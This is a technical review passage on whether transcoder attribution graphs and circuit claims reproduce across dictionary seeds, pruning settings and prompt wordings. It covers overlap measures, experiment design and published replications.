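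### What the second seed leaves out

The transfer theorem has a version for graphs that contain only active features. It holds exactly if the maps are exact and every active feature in seed A is a combination of features that are also active in seed B. If some of those features are inactive, their share of each edge is lost. In the Texas example, if the feature with direction $b_2$ is inactive on the prompt, the rebuilt edge is 0.6 instead of 1.0.

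Li's scores separate this loss from the loss due to imperfect maps. When masking removes seed B's inactive features, the transfer misses 0.53 of the graph's squared size. Without masking, it still misses 0.15, which is due to imperfect maps. Masking accounts for the other 0.38.

Li suspected that the missing features were just below the TopK cutoff, with a small negative margin. To test this, Li restored inactive features to seed B's graph, starting with those nearest the cutoff. Restoring the nearest tenth recovered 73% of the loss from masking, which brings the score to about 0.75, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. For the pair with the same starting weights, the nearest tenth recovered 76%.

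A tenth of the inactive features is about 1,635 per layer, compared with 32 active ones, so many of them may be well below the cutoff. Showing them would also be an impractical way to make graphs agree, because the graph between the two layers would have more than two thousand times as many possible edges.

The ranking by margin also partly follows from geometry. If an active feature in seed A is a sum of several directions in seed B, those directions point roughly the same way as the activation, which tends to give their features high encoder scores. These features should therefore rank near the cutoff even if a small change would not switch them on. The experiment is good evidence that seed B has the missing directions and gives their features relatively high scores, but weaker evidence that small score differences determine which ones appear.

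For each active layer-4 feature, Li looked for a counterpart in the other seed's dictionary with a decoder cosine of at least 0.9. When there was one, it was active at the same token 84% of the time, compared with 8% after shuffling the tokens. So even a feature with a very close counterpart would have no matching node in about one graph in six. If both ends of an edge had such counterparts, and their chances of being active were independent, both nodes would be present about 71% of the time.

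### Why TopK activations jump

Suppose a TopK dictionary keeps two features per token, and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If the third score rises by 0.2, that feature's activation jumps from 0 to 3.1, and the second feature's drops from 3.0 to 0. Under ReLU, the cutoff is at zero, so a score that rises from −0.1 to 0.1 changes the activation only from 0 to 0.1.

Li measured the size of this effect within single dictionaries by setting one active feature at the earlier layer to zero and recording which features switched on or off at the next layer. With the eight TopK runs, at least one feature switched in 92% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched accounted for an average of 79% of the squared change in the activations. On a public pair of ReLU SAEs for a closely related Pythia model, at least one feature switched in 69% of cases, but the features that switched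 accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the activation rule, because the SAEs also differed in other ways. The ReLU SAEs came from a different library, had a different training budget, and had about 87 active features per token, compared with 16 in the public TopK SAEs for the same model. But TopK activations jump at the cutoff while ReLU activations only bend, regardless of how the SAEs were trained, so at least part of the gap should persist in a fairer comparison.

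A further check supports the role of the cutoff. Standard attribution graphs predict the effect of an intervention with the set of active features held fixed. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to every feature's score and then applies TopK again. When one feature was set to zero in Li's SAEs, this lowered the median error in the predicted activations from 0.84 to 0.05, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1. The linear approximation of the model was therefore adequate in most cases, and nearly all of the error came from keeping the old set of active features.

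For transcoders, these results suggest that graphs from ReLU dictionaries may agree better across seeds. If a ReLU feature is barely active in one seed and inactive in the other, its outgoing edges are small, because each edge includes the feature's activation as a factor. The feature would have little influence, and pruning would probably remove it. But Li's matrix $W$ leaves out the activation, so all the edges of a ReLU feature would still appear at once when its score passed zero. The same experiment on ReLU SAEs might therefore also show a large loss from masking.

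JumpReLU is harder to predict. A feature's activation jumps from zero to its threshold, so a dictionary with low thresholds should behave much like ReLU, while one with high thresholds should have jumps like those of TopK. But unlike in TopK, each feature has its own fixed threshold, so a rise in one feature's score can't turn another feature off. Li defines the margin for JumpReLU as the score minus the threshold but tests no JumpReLU dictionaries.

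Both types of jump can occur in the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) that people use for graphs. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that trains CLTs with JumpReLU by default and also supports TopK. The CLT of Zhuo and colleagues uses a form of TopK.

### Whether the missing features affect the output

Losing many edges would matter less if the lost features had little effect on the model's behaviour. Li has some evidence for this from a test on the public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Using prompts of the form "The author near the cabinets", Li measured how strongly the model preferred the verb form that agrees with the subject. Li rescaled one layer-3 feature at a time, predicted the new layer-4 activations, put the predictions into the model and compared the resulting change in preference with the true change.

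The margin graph predicted the activations better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the output worse. Its average error on the output was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The features that the margin graph switched on accounted for only 8% of the true change in the output.

The SAE's reconstruction error explains this. When one feature switches on and another switches off, the SAE's output changes by roughly the cutoff times the distance between their decoder directions, however small the change in the model. In the model itself, a change in the reconstruction error cancels most of this excess. Li's test held the reconstruction error fixed, so the excess reached the output, and even the exact new activations gave an average error of 0.269.

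Something similar could happen between seeds. If a Texas feature falls just below the cutoff in seed B, part of its contribution may move to the error node or to other features without changing the model's output. The graphs would then differ more than the computation they describe. But Li compared predictions within one dictionary, on one grammatical task. Nobody has measured how much the features lost between seeds contribute to an answer.

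### Direct tests on transcoders

As of 4 December 2026, no preprint appears to report directly testing reproducibility by retraining transcoders from new seeds and comparing complete attribution graphs for the same prompts. Someone may have done so informally, for example for a blog post.

Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders at only one layer, so they could compare features but not edges between layers. They also compared graphs built from public per-layer transcoders with graphs built from the model's own MLP neurons, which do not depend on a transcoder seed. Many transcoder nodes had a neuron counterpart with similar connections and a similar effect on the logits. This is encouraging for those nodes, but it doesn't show whether a second transcoder would include them.

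*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports "circuit stability across seeds", but its seeds control which example texts are used to find a circuit in Gemma 2 2B, while the SAEs stay the same. Between two samples of examples, the overlap in edges (those in both circuits divided by those in either) was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors built by averaging the circuits' decoder directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. A circuit built from many examples can therefore vary considerably without any retraining, so a reseeding experiment on such circuits would need to hold the examples fixed. An attribution graph for a single prompt doesn't have this source of variation.

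A direct test is now feasible for a small model. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Training five seeds would take about 680 GPU-hours, and all five could reuse the model activations that the library saves to disk.

Li's experiment omits much of what such a test would cover. Its graph connects two neighbouring layers at a single token and has no input tokens, error nodes or output logits. The Dallas graph needs edges between tokens, because attention has to carry information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. Li also did not prune the graphs or group features into supernodes, so the score of 0.47 doesn't show whether two readers would reach the same conclusion.

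The transfer theorem also applies to per-layer transcoders, since their direct edges also consist of an encoder direction, a Jacobian and a decoder direction. However, good maps may be harder to find for the encoder directions. Most encoder directions in Li's SAEs had no good sparse combination in the other seed, even though each starts as a copy of its decoder direction. In TopK transcoders, many encoder directions stay close to their random starting points. The condition is stricter for a CLT, because the same weights would have to reconstruct a feature's decoder directions for all the layers it writes to.

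Even exact maps at every layer would not make longer paths agree. Suppose a middle feature has activation $x$ in seed B and $2x - 1$ in seed A, with the same decoder direction in both. If $x = 1$ on the prompt, both features have activation 1 and write the same vector. The maps are exact, with a weight of 2 for the encoder and 1 for the decoder. But the edge from an earlier Dallas feature that supplies all of $x$ has a weight of 1 in seed B and 2 in seed A, where the bias subtracts the extra 1. The path from Dallas through the middle feature to the answer is therefore twice as strong in seed A as in seed B.

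## Sensitivity analyses: comparing pruned graphs, paths and supernodes

Readers of an attribution graph see only what is left after pruning, so a test of reproducibility needs measures that work on pruned graphs. It also needs a baseline for how much graphs vary when the dictionary stays the same, because changing the pruning threshold or the wording of the prompt also changes the graph.

### Measures of overlap

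The most common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of items in either. With graphs from two seeds, a researcher first has to match the features. If graph A has $n_A$ features, graph B has $n_B$, and $m$ matched pairs have a node in both graphs, then

$$J = \frac{m}{n_A + n_B - m}.$$

If two graphs have ten features each and four of them match, the graphs have 16 distinct features between them, so $J = 4/16 = 0.25$.

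This counts a feature with 30% of the influence the same as one with 1%. A weighted version uses each feature's share of the total influence of all the features in its graph. If $w^A_i$ and $w^B_i$ are the shares of the two features in matched pair $i$, the weighted overlap is

$$O = \sum_i \min(w^A_i, w^B_i).$$

If the four matched features have shares of 0.30, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 in both graphs, the weighted overlap is 0.70. The six unmatched features in each graph lower the Jaccard index a great deal but have only 30% of the influence. If the shares in graph B were instead 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, the matched features would still have 70% of the influence in each graph, but the overlap would be only 0.45 because that influence is distributed differently among the four. Some researchers may prefer a weighted Jaccard index, which divides the same sum by the sum of the larger shares. In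 the first case it gives $0.70/1.30 = 0.54$ instead of 0.70, so a paper has to state which formula it uses.

The measured similarity also depends on which nodes are counted. Input tokens and output logits don't depend on the seed, so including them makes the graphs look more alike. With 11 tokens and one logit, the Jaccard index in the example would rise from 0.25 to $16/28 = 0.57$. Error nodes are also easy to match by layer and position, although their contents differ between seeds. It is better to leave all of these out and report the error nodes' share of influence separately. If error nodes had half the influence in both graphs, an overlap of 0.70 among features would cover only 35% of the total influence.

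The same index works for edges if an edge counts as shared when it connects matched features and has the same sign in both graphs. If each graph has 20 edges between features and they share five, the edge overlap is $5/35 = 0.14$. Edge overlap is usually lower than node overlap because none of an unmatched feature's edges can be shared. A weighted version should use each edge's share of its target's input, multiplied by the target's influence, rather than the raw weight, which depends on how the features are scaled.

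To compare paths, a researcher can multiply the input shares along each path from a token to the logit, rank the paths in each graph by this product, and compare the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. $\tau$ is the number of pairs of paths in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If two graphs share four paths and differ only in the order of the top two, five of the six pairs agree and $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. The calculation excludes paths without a counterpart in the other graph, so $\tau$ could be 1 even if graph B lacked the strongest path in graph A. Interpreting $\tau$ therefore also requires knowing the share of total path strength that the common paths carry.

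The coarsest comparison is between supernodes. Suppose a rule sorts the ten features of each graph into Dallas, Texas and say-Austin groups. These groups have 25%, 35% and 40% of the influence in graph A, and 30%, 30% and 40% in graph B. The weighted overlap is $0.25 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.95$, even though only four features match. The same sum over the edges between supernodes would test whether the groups connect the same way. However, coarse groups automatically raise the score, and a single supernode containing every feature would score 1. A useful baseline is the score after shuffling the features among the supernodes within each graph.

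### How path agreement decays

If each feature recurs with probability $p$, independently of the others, a path of $n$ features recurs with probability $p^n$. The table shows this probability for several measured values of $p$, including three from Peng and colleagues, who also retrained their SAEs on Gemini text embeddings with new seeds.

| Dictionary | Features that recur | Path of three | Path of five |
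|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, Gemini embeddings, 512 features | 91.8% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| SAE, Gemini embeddings, 4,096 features | 87.0% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| SAE, GPT-2, 16,384 features | 75% | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| SAE, Gemini embeddings, 32,768 features | 54.5% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Transcoder, Gemma 3 4B, 32k features | 30% | 0.027 | 0.002 |

Features probably do not recur independently of one another, and how often they all recur together depends heavily on whether they do. Three features that each recur 75% of the time could all recur together anywhere from 25% of the time, if their failures never coincide, to 75% of the time, if their failures always coincide.

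One reason for doubt is that neuron features recurred about 90% of the time in Shabalin and Piotrowski's smallest transcoder, while all other features recurred about 9% of the time. A path of three neuron features would recur with probability 0.73, and a path of three other features with probability 0.0007. About a quarter of the features were neuron features, so if every path contained only one kind, the average over paths would be nearly 0.2, about seven times the figure in the table. Real paths probably mix the two kinds, so their average should lie between the table's figure and 0.2.

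The GPT-2 features were similarly split, so an average of 0.42 would mostly reflect a mix of paths that almost always recur and paths that almost never do, with few individual paths having a 42% chance of recurring.

Training is another source of dependence. Per-layer transcoders train separately, so if each layer has its own seed, chance differences in one layer's training don't affect the others. The layers of a CLT train together, so an early feature can learn to write what a later feature would otherwise have written. A path can then lose its middle step and change its first step at the same time.

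A feature's counterpart can also be inactive on the prompt. In Li's SAEs, close counterparts were active on the same token 84% of the time. If the same holds here, a recurrence rate of 0.75 falls to 0.63 per feature and 0.25 for a path of three features, before checking whether the edges agree.

Paths between supernodes should recur more often than paths between single features, because a step counts as matched if any feature in its supernode recurs. If a supernode has five features and each recurs with probability 0.30, at least one recurs with probability $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$. A path through three such supernodes would have at least one matched feature at every step with probability 0.58, compared with 0.027 for a path through three single features. This calculation again assumes independence, and a supernode that keeps only one of its five features may have lost most of its influence.

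### Supernodes from a fixed rule

When people group features by hand, two graphs can differ because the features were grouped differently. A program that applies the same rule to both graphs removes this source of variation. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes such a rule and tests it on a public CLT with about 2.5 million features for Gemma 2 2B.

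Their method starts by asking a language model for four or five probe prompts that resemble the original prompt but vary its content. For the Dallas prompt, one probe is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program then records where each feature in the graph is most active in each probe. It uses a fixed list of 87 function words, such as "is" and "the", to separate grammatical words from words with content, and assigns each feature the first role that fits:

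- A dictionary feature has its peak on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes and has no other peak.
- A say-X feature has its peak on function words, is at layer 7 or later, and takes its name from a nearby content word.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the prompt, with no clear peak.
- A concept feature has peaks on several related content words. This role also takes most of the features that are left.

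Features with the same role and name form a supernode. For example, one feature was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which could have meant it detected that word. In the probes, it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", whichever came just before "capital", so the rule placed it in a "Say (capital)" supernode.

On the Dallas graph, the rule sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including Texas, Dallas and Say (Austin). Paths through these supernodes carried 53% of the influence from the input tokens to the output. The share was 30% for the supernodes in a public annotation, where a person had grouped about 20 features.

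Birardi and Paulo checked the supernodes with swaps like the one from Texas to California. For each pair of states, they suppressed the first state's supernodes, amplified the second's, and let the model continue the prompt. A swap succeeded if the continuation included the first token of the second state's capital. As a control, they used the same number of random features from the same layers but outside the supernodes.

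| Task | Pairs | Supernodes | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The success rates for the supernodes are somewhat inflated because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes for each pair, searched for a good steering strength, and counted the best result. With all three kinds of supernode at the default strength, about 31% of the state swaps succeeded. For the random features, they ran a similar search over strengths and counted the best of three draws, so the gap between supernodes and random features is still convincing.

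They also compared the rule with the human annotation, using Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources. Swaps with the rule's supernodes made the model answer Austin for 40 states, and swaps with the human ones did so for 38. The hundred most influential features, without any grouping, worked for six states, and the human supernodes with shuffled labels worked for none. These results are good evidence for the rule, but they also show a limit of the swap test. The rule's version amplified an average of 96.5 features per swap and the human version only four, so two very different groupings of one graph passed about equally often. Two seeds could therefore both pass a swap test with quite different Texas supernodes.

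The rule is useful for comparing seeds because its cutoffs use only the positions of peaks and ratios between activations, so doubling a feature's activation everywhere would not change its role. When Birardi and Paulo moved each of the four main cutoffs by 10%, only between 0.05% and 1.5% of features changed role. They state elsewhere that they ran no formal sensitivity test, so this is probably best taken as an informal check. They tuned the cutoffs on trial graphs from one dictionary and leave other dictionaries as an open question.

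A researcher comparing seeds would have to write the probes once and use them for every dictionary, so that differences in the analyst's judgement don't affect the comparison. The grouping could still differ near a cutoff, for instance if a feature peaked on "Texas" in one seed while its counterpart in another sometimes peaked on "Dallas". That difference would belong in the comparison because it would come from the seed.

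*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) groups features by their place in the computation. For each prompt, it calculates how much each input token contributes to a feature's activation and how much the feature contributes to each of the leading output logits. Two features are similar if both sets of contributions are similar, and a clustering algorithm groups similar features into supernodes. The paper tests this method on the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, but it suits reseeded transcoders well because the tokens and logits are the same for every seed. A researcher could pool the features from two seeds, cluster them together, and check whether each cluster contains features from both, without matching any decoder directions.

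This method could add variation of its own, because the researcher chooses the number of clusters and the last step, k-means, usually starts from random points. The clusters on state-capital prompts were also not well separated. They scored 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means compact and distinct clusters. A small change in the features might therefore move many of them to another cluster.

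A language model can also group features into supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave GPT-5 mini written descriptions of the features in graphs from per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, it produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country 97 times. Two of the other three graphs contained suitable features that it had missed, and one contained none. This method needs no hand-written rules about peaks, but a language model may group the same descriptions differently each time. A researcher comparing two seeds would have to group each graph several times and measure that variation too.

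### What varies when the dictionary stays the same

Pruning can change a graph drastically without any retraining. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, built attribution graphs from public transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and pruned each graph under several settings. For each edge $e$, Parekh calculates an inclusion frequency,

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[e \in E^{(b)}],$$

where $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges left under setting $b$ and $B$ is the number of settings. Edges with a frequency of 1 form the consensus circuit.

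The pruning settings must not be nested. If each one keeps everything a stricter one keeps, the consensus is just the strictest graph. Parekh avoids this by combining a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold in some settings and doing the reverse in others. Across nine such settings, pairs of pruned versions of the same graph had a mean Jaccard index of 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama.

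Part of this disagreement comes from differences in size. If one version has 200 edges and another has the same 200 plus 400 more, their Jaccard index is 0.33, even though the larger version contains every edge in the smaller one. Size can't explain a low score between graphs from two seeds with the same number of edges, so a score of 0.33 between them would be a worse result.

Parekh describes the consensus circuits as about 40 times smaller than the union of all versions. The published counts behind this ratio come from a run with three nested settings, where 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union, appeared in every version. Nesting makes this consensus the same as the strictest graph, so the ratio mostly reflects how loose the loosest setting was. The runs without nesting are more informative. With nine settings on Gemma, the consensus kept 81% of the total absolute edge weight on average and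 was identical to a single version on only eight of 50 prompts.

To test whether consensus features affect the model, Parekh replaced their activations on one prompt with those from a prompt that has a different answer, and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. Over 20 prompts, the mean shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes chosen to have similar influence. Replacing every node in the union gave a mean shift of 34.2. The consensus nodes clearly matter, but it is odd that the influence-matched nodes had less effect than random ones. This may be because good matches were scarce. In a run with 25 settings, edges that survived all 25 had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one, so few nodes outside the consensus can have been as influential as those inside it.

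The choice of examples matters when a circuit describes a task instead of a single prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) searched without a dictionary for circuits among components such as attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. It used 100 versions of each dataset, resampled with replacement. The resulting circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for fresh examples from the same source and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling may lower the overlap because it repeats some examples and leaves out others.

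Some of the variation comes from the model's behaviour. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. The search method sometimes had an even larger effect. Two settings applied to the same model and task gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges (Jaccard index 0.086).

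*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* presents a method that reduces the variance from resampling, but attributes the variance from rephrasing to the model itself, which tends to use different circuits for prompts with different templates. Two graphs for differently worded prompts can therefore differ and both be right. This can't explain differences between graphs from two transcoder seeds on the same prompt.

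High overlap is not always evidence of agreement either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits for different examples of a task share a core of important components, but that circuits for different tasks also overlap substantially, mostly because they contain the same MLP layers. Removing one task's circuit harmed performance on a second task about as much as removing the second task's own circuit. Dictionary features are much more specific than whole layers, but some, such as features for punctuation, might appear in the graph of almost any prompt.

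Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, give an example of misleading overlap. They trained transformers on short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The study compares different models, so it doesn't directly test the effect of dictionary seeds. On proofs that both models solved, their ten highest-scoring groups of connections had a Jaccard index of 0.16, compared with 0.155 for groups sampled at random in proportion to their scores.

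The top ten attention heads seemed to agree much better, with an overlap of 0.67, so a July 2026 abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* called the set of heads stable. Sheng and Fu dropped that conclusion in the current version. Many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by list order, which favoured the same heads in both models. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.03.

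Repeating the search on a single model gave a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections. But in the sparse model, random sets of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77, so even this agreement was barely above chance. The table compares these results.

| Study | What changed | Items compared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parekh | Pruning settings | Edges of an attribution graph | 0.33–0.35 |
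| Méloux and colleagues | Resampled examples | Connections between components | 0.56 |
| Méloux and colleagues | Fresh examples | Connections between components | 0.79 |
| Méloux and colleagues | Paraphrased prompts | Connections between components | 0.80 |
| Sheng and Fu | Repeated search, same model | Groups of connections | 0.78–0.80 |
| Sheng and Fu | Different model | Groups of connections | 0.14–0.16 |

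None of these numbers can be used directly as a baseline for seeds, because each study compared different items. For a single prompt, building the graph twice from the same dictionary with the same settings should give the same graph, apart from rounding, so any Jaccard index below 1 between two seeds is an effect of retraining. Comparing this effect with the effect of pruning helps to judge whether it is large enough to worry about. If a new seed changes a graph less than an arbitrary choice of pruning threshold does, researchers who accept the variation from thresholds have little reason to object to the variation from seeds.

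### Separating the seed from pruning and wording

Comparing these effects requires measuring them all in one experiment, on the same model and with the same measure. A reasonable version would use five seeds, 20 facts with three wordings each, and three pruning settings. Running every combination would give 300 unpruned graphs and 900 pruned ones. Training the five dictionaries would take most of the compute.

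Pairs of graphs from this experiment can then isolate one source at a time:

| What differs between the two graphs | What the overlap measures |
|---|---|
| Seed only | The effect of retraining |
| Pruning setting only | The effect of the threshold |
| Wording only | Differences in the model's computation and in which features pick it up |
| Seed and pruning setting | Whether the two effects add up |
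| Seed and fact | The overlap between unrelated graphs |

The last row gives a baseline, the overlap between unrelated graphs. If graphs of the same prompt from two seeds have an overlap of 0.25, that is much stronger evidence of reproducibility when the baseline is 0.02 than when it is 0.20. A study should also test its matching software by comparing one dictionary with a reordered and rescaled copy of itself, which should give an overlap of 1, apart from rounding.

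Overlap describes a pair of graphs, but a conclusion often depends on a number from one graph, such as the share of influence that passes through the Texas supernode. For a given fact, one can write that number as

$$y_{swt} = \mu + a_s + b_w + c_t + r_{swt},$$

where $a_s$, $b_w$ and $c_t$ are the effects of the seed, the wording and the threshold, and $r_{swt}$ is whatever these separate effects do not explain. Suppose that the Texas share is 0.30 in seed A and 0.20 in seed B with loose pruning, and 0.40 and 0.30 with strict pruning. The seed and the threshold each change the share by 0.10, and their effects simply add. If seed B's share under strict pruning were 0.10 instead, the gap between the seeds would grow from 0.10 to 0.30. The threshold would then be making the seeds look more different than they do in the fuller graphs.

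The researcher should compare the graphs before pruning as well as after. Li's transfer scores for SAE graphs suggest that much of the disagreement arises when the activation rule selects features, and pruning adds a second selection. Pruning can also leave graphs of different sizes. A cutoff of 80% of influence may keep 50 nodes for one seed and 100 for another, which would limit their Jaccard index to at most 0.5. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of nodes would show how much of the difference is due to size.

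The nine hundred graphs contain only five independent draws of the seed. Five seeds form ten pairs, and each seed belongs to four of them, so one unusual run affects 40% of the comparisons. A sound estimate of the uncertainty has to resample whole seeds, with all their graphs, and it will be rough because there are only five seeds.

Per-layer transcoders allow a more detailed design that needs less compute. Because each layer trains separately, a researcher can replace the transcoder at one layer with a reseeded one and keep the others, which shows where in the model the seed matters most. A CLT doesn't allow this because its layers train together. Two runs for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers could be combined into $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, replacement models. These would be enough to study how differences at several layers build up along a path, though they would not be independent samples.

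### Inclusion frequencies over seeds

Parekh's inclusion frequency carries over to seeds if each $E^{(b)}$ is the graph from one seed, pruned in the same way. Parekh adapted the idea from stability selection, a statistical method that repeats an analysis on random subsets of the data and keeps what appears often. That method limits the number of false findings under certain assumptions, but a hand-picked list of thresholds doesn't meet them, and Parekh claims no such guarantee. The frequency is easier to interpret over seeds because they are independent draws, so it estimates the probability that an edge will appear in the graph from a new seed. An edge can still have a frequency of 1 if it reflects a shortcut that every seed learns.

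The estimate is imprecise with few seeds. If an edge appears in all of five graphs, the 95% lower confidence bound on its probability is only 0.55. The bound rises to 0.86 if the edge appears in all of 20 graphs, and to 0.95 if it appears in all of 59.

A harder problem is deciding when two edges are the same. Changing the pruning threshold doesn't change the features, so edges can be matched directly. Across seeds, whether two edges count as the same depends on the rule for matching features, and the matches can be inconsistent. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, a feature in seed A can match one in seed B about 45 degrees away, which can match one in seed C another 45 degrees away, so the features in A and C could be nearly perpendicular.

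One solution is to take seed A's graph as the reference and count, for each of its edges, how many other seeds have an edge of the same sign between matching features. This doesn't require matching features among the other seeds, but it misses edges that are absent from A, so each seed should be the reference in turn. Another solution is to count edges between supernodes named by a fixed rule. This measures, for example, how often a graph has an edge from Texas to Say (Austin), which is closer to the claims people make from these graphs.

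An edge's frequency across seeds is worth keeping separate from its frequency across pruning thresholds. Suppose an edge appears in half of the graphs from ten seeds and ten pruning settings. It might appear for five seeds under every setting, in which case its presence depends on the dictionary. It might instead appear for all ten seeds but only under the five looser settings, in which case it is found with every dictionary and only its rank is in doubt. The combined frequency is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the edge depends on the seed.

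## Published circuit claims: which kinds have been reproduced with other dictionaries

Nobody appears to have retrained the transcoders behind a published circuit with a different random seed. Several groups have looked for the same circuits with other dictionaries, in a few cases on the same language model. Their results are indirect evidence about the effect of changing seeds, and the strength of that evidence depends on the claim.

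### Five kinds of claim

Researchers draw roughly five kinds of claim from attribution graphs. For each kind, the table gives one example from the Dallas circuit and one from another published case.

| Claim | Dallas circuit | Another case |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses an intermediate concept | Texas comes between Dallas and Austin | Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it |
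| One concept feeds another | Texas promotes Austin | A rhyme sound promotes "rabbit" and "habit" |
| A particular feature plays a role | One Texas feature helps to promote Austin | One GPT-2 feature is active on years ending near 11 and promotes larger numbers |
| A number of features or a share of influence | Six features form the Texas supernode | Three partial endings and a full "-ent" ending promote rhymes for "bent" |
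| A path is absent | Dallas does not drive the say-a-capital features | "National" has almost no influence on the acronym "DAG" |

The "rabbit" example comes from a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

If another dictionary splits a concept into different features, it can still support the claim that the model uses the concept, but not a claim about how many features represent it.

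### Replications on the same model

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas analysis on Gemma 2 2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They labelled the graph by hand and found a Texas supernode, then found a California supernode for the matching Oakland prompt. To test these supernodes, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 0.30.

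The Dallas graph that the paper links to may come from the per-layer transcoders, even if the intervention used the CLT. A CLT of that size has about 96,000 features per layer, but every feature number in the graph is below 16,000. The paper's other example, which uses per-layer transcoders, has feature numbers in the same range.

Other work on Gemma 2 2B covers both architectures. Birardi and Paulo's state swaps used a CLT, while Patel and colleagues found the intermediate step 97 times out of 100 with per-layer transcoders. Patel and colleagues' graphs had only about 40 to 80 features each, so the intermediate concept was among the most influential parts. When they intervened on the supernodes, setting the features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model had answered the prompt correctly.

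These studies agree that there is a Texas supernode and that the model uses it, but they do not compare the CLT's individual Texas features or edges with those of the per-layer transcoders. The interventions are better evidence than the labels, which are not fully independent. Even the language model that grouped Patel and colleagues' features received the prompt and Gemma's three most likely answers, and could have inferred from them that Texas was the missing step.

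In an August 2025 overview, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B also has the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The Haiku and Gemma graphs thus appear to show the same two routes, although nobody has compared the routes' relative strength. The overview describes replications that "reproduced many of the findings" of the original work, but gives examples rather than a count of successes and failures.

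One of the overview's examples concerns Llama 3.2 1B and sentence fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may or may not be the object of "changed". Transcoder circuits contained features for the end of a clause and for a sentence's subject, in line with work by Hanna and Mueller. Intervening on the clause features changed how the model continued the fragment, which supports the labels and the conclusion. Both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders exist for the model, but the overview does not compare their results.

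The results for GPT-2 agree less well. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used CLTs to study how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had traced the same behaviour to attention heads and MLPs without using a dictionary. The CLT features did promote larger numbers, so the broad conclusion held. But some were active only for a narrow range of years, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrowness probably comes from how sparse transcoders learn to represent computation. Goodfire based its comparison mainly on reading one prompt's graph.

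For addition, the two accounts conflict. Kantamneni and co-authors found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead show lookup-table features, each for a particular combination of inputs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues explain that training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry, so it can break a smooth curve into separate pieces. A transcoder trained with a new seed would probably do the same, so finding lookup-table features with two seeds would not be evidence against the helix.

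### What a different dictionary tests

Replacing a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with per-layer transcoders changes the architecture, the number of features, the training code and the seed all at once. The Texas step still appeared after these changes, so it is unlikely to depend on one set of starting weights. It is also unlikely to be a shortcut that CLT training may favour, a possibility that retraining a CLT with a new seed could not rule out. Agreement between different kinds of dictionary is therefore stronger evidence for a claim than agreement between seeds.

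Disagreement is harder to interpret. If the per-layer graphs had lacked a Texas supernode, the seed or any of the other changes could have been the cause.

The number of dictionaries tested also matters. If we treat the CLT and the per-layer transcoders as two random draws from the same population of dictionaries, two successes out of two give a 95% lower confidence bound of only 0.22 on the probability that a third would succeed. Testing a hundred prompts doesn't raise this bound, because they all use the same set of transcoders.

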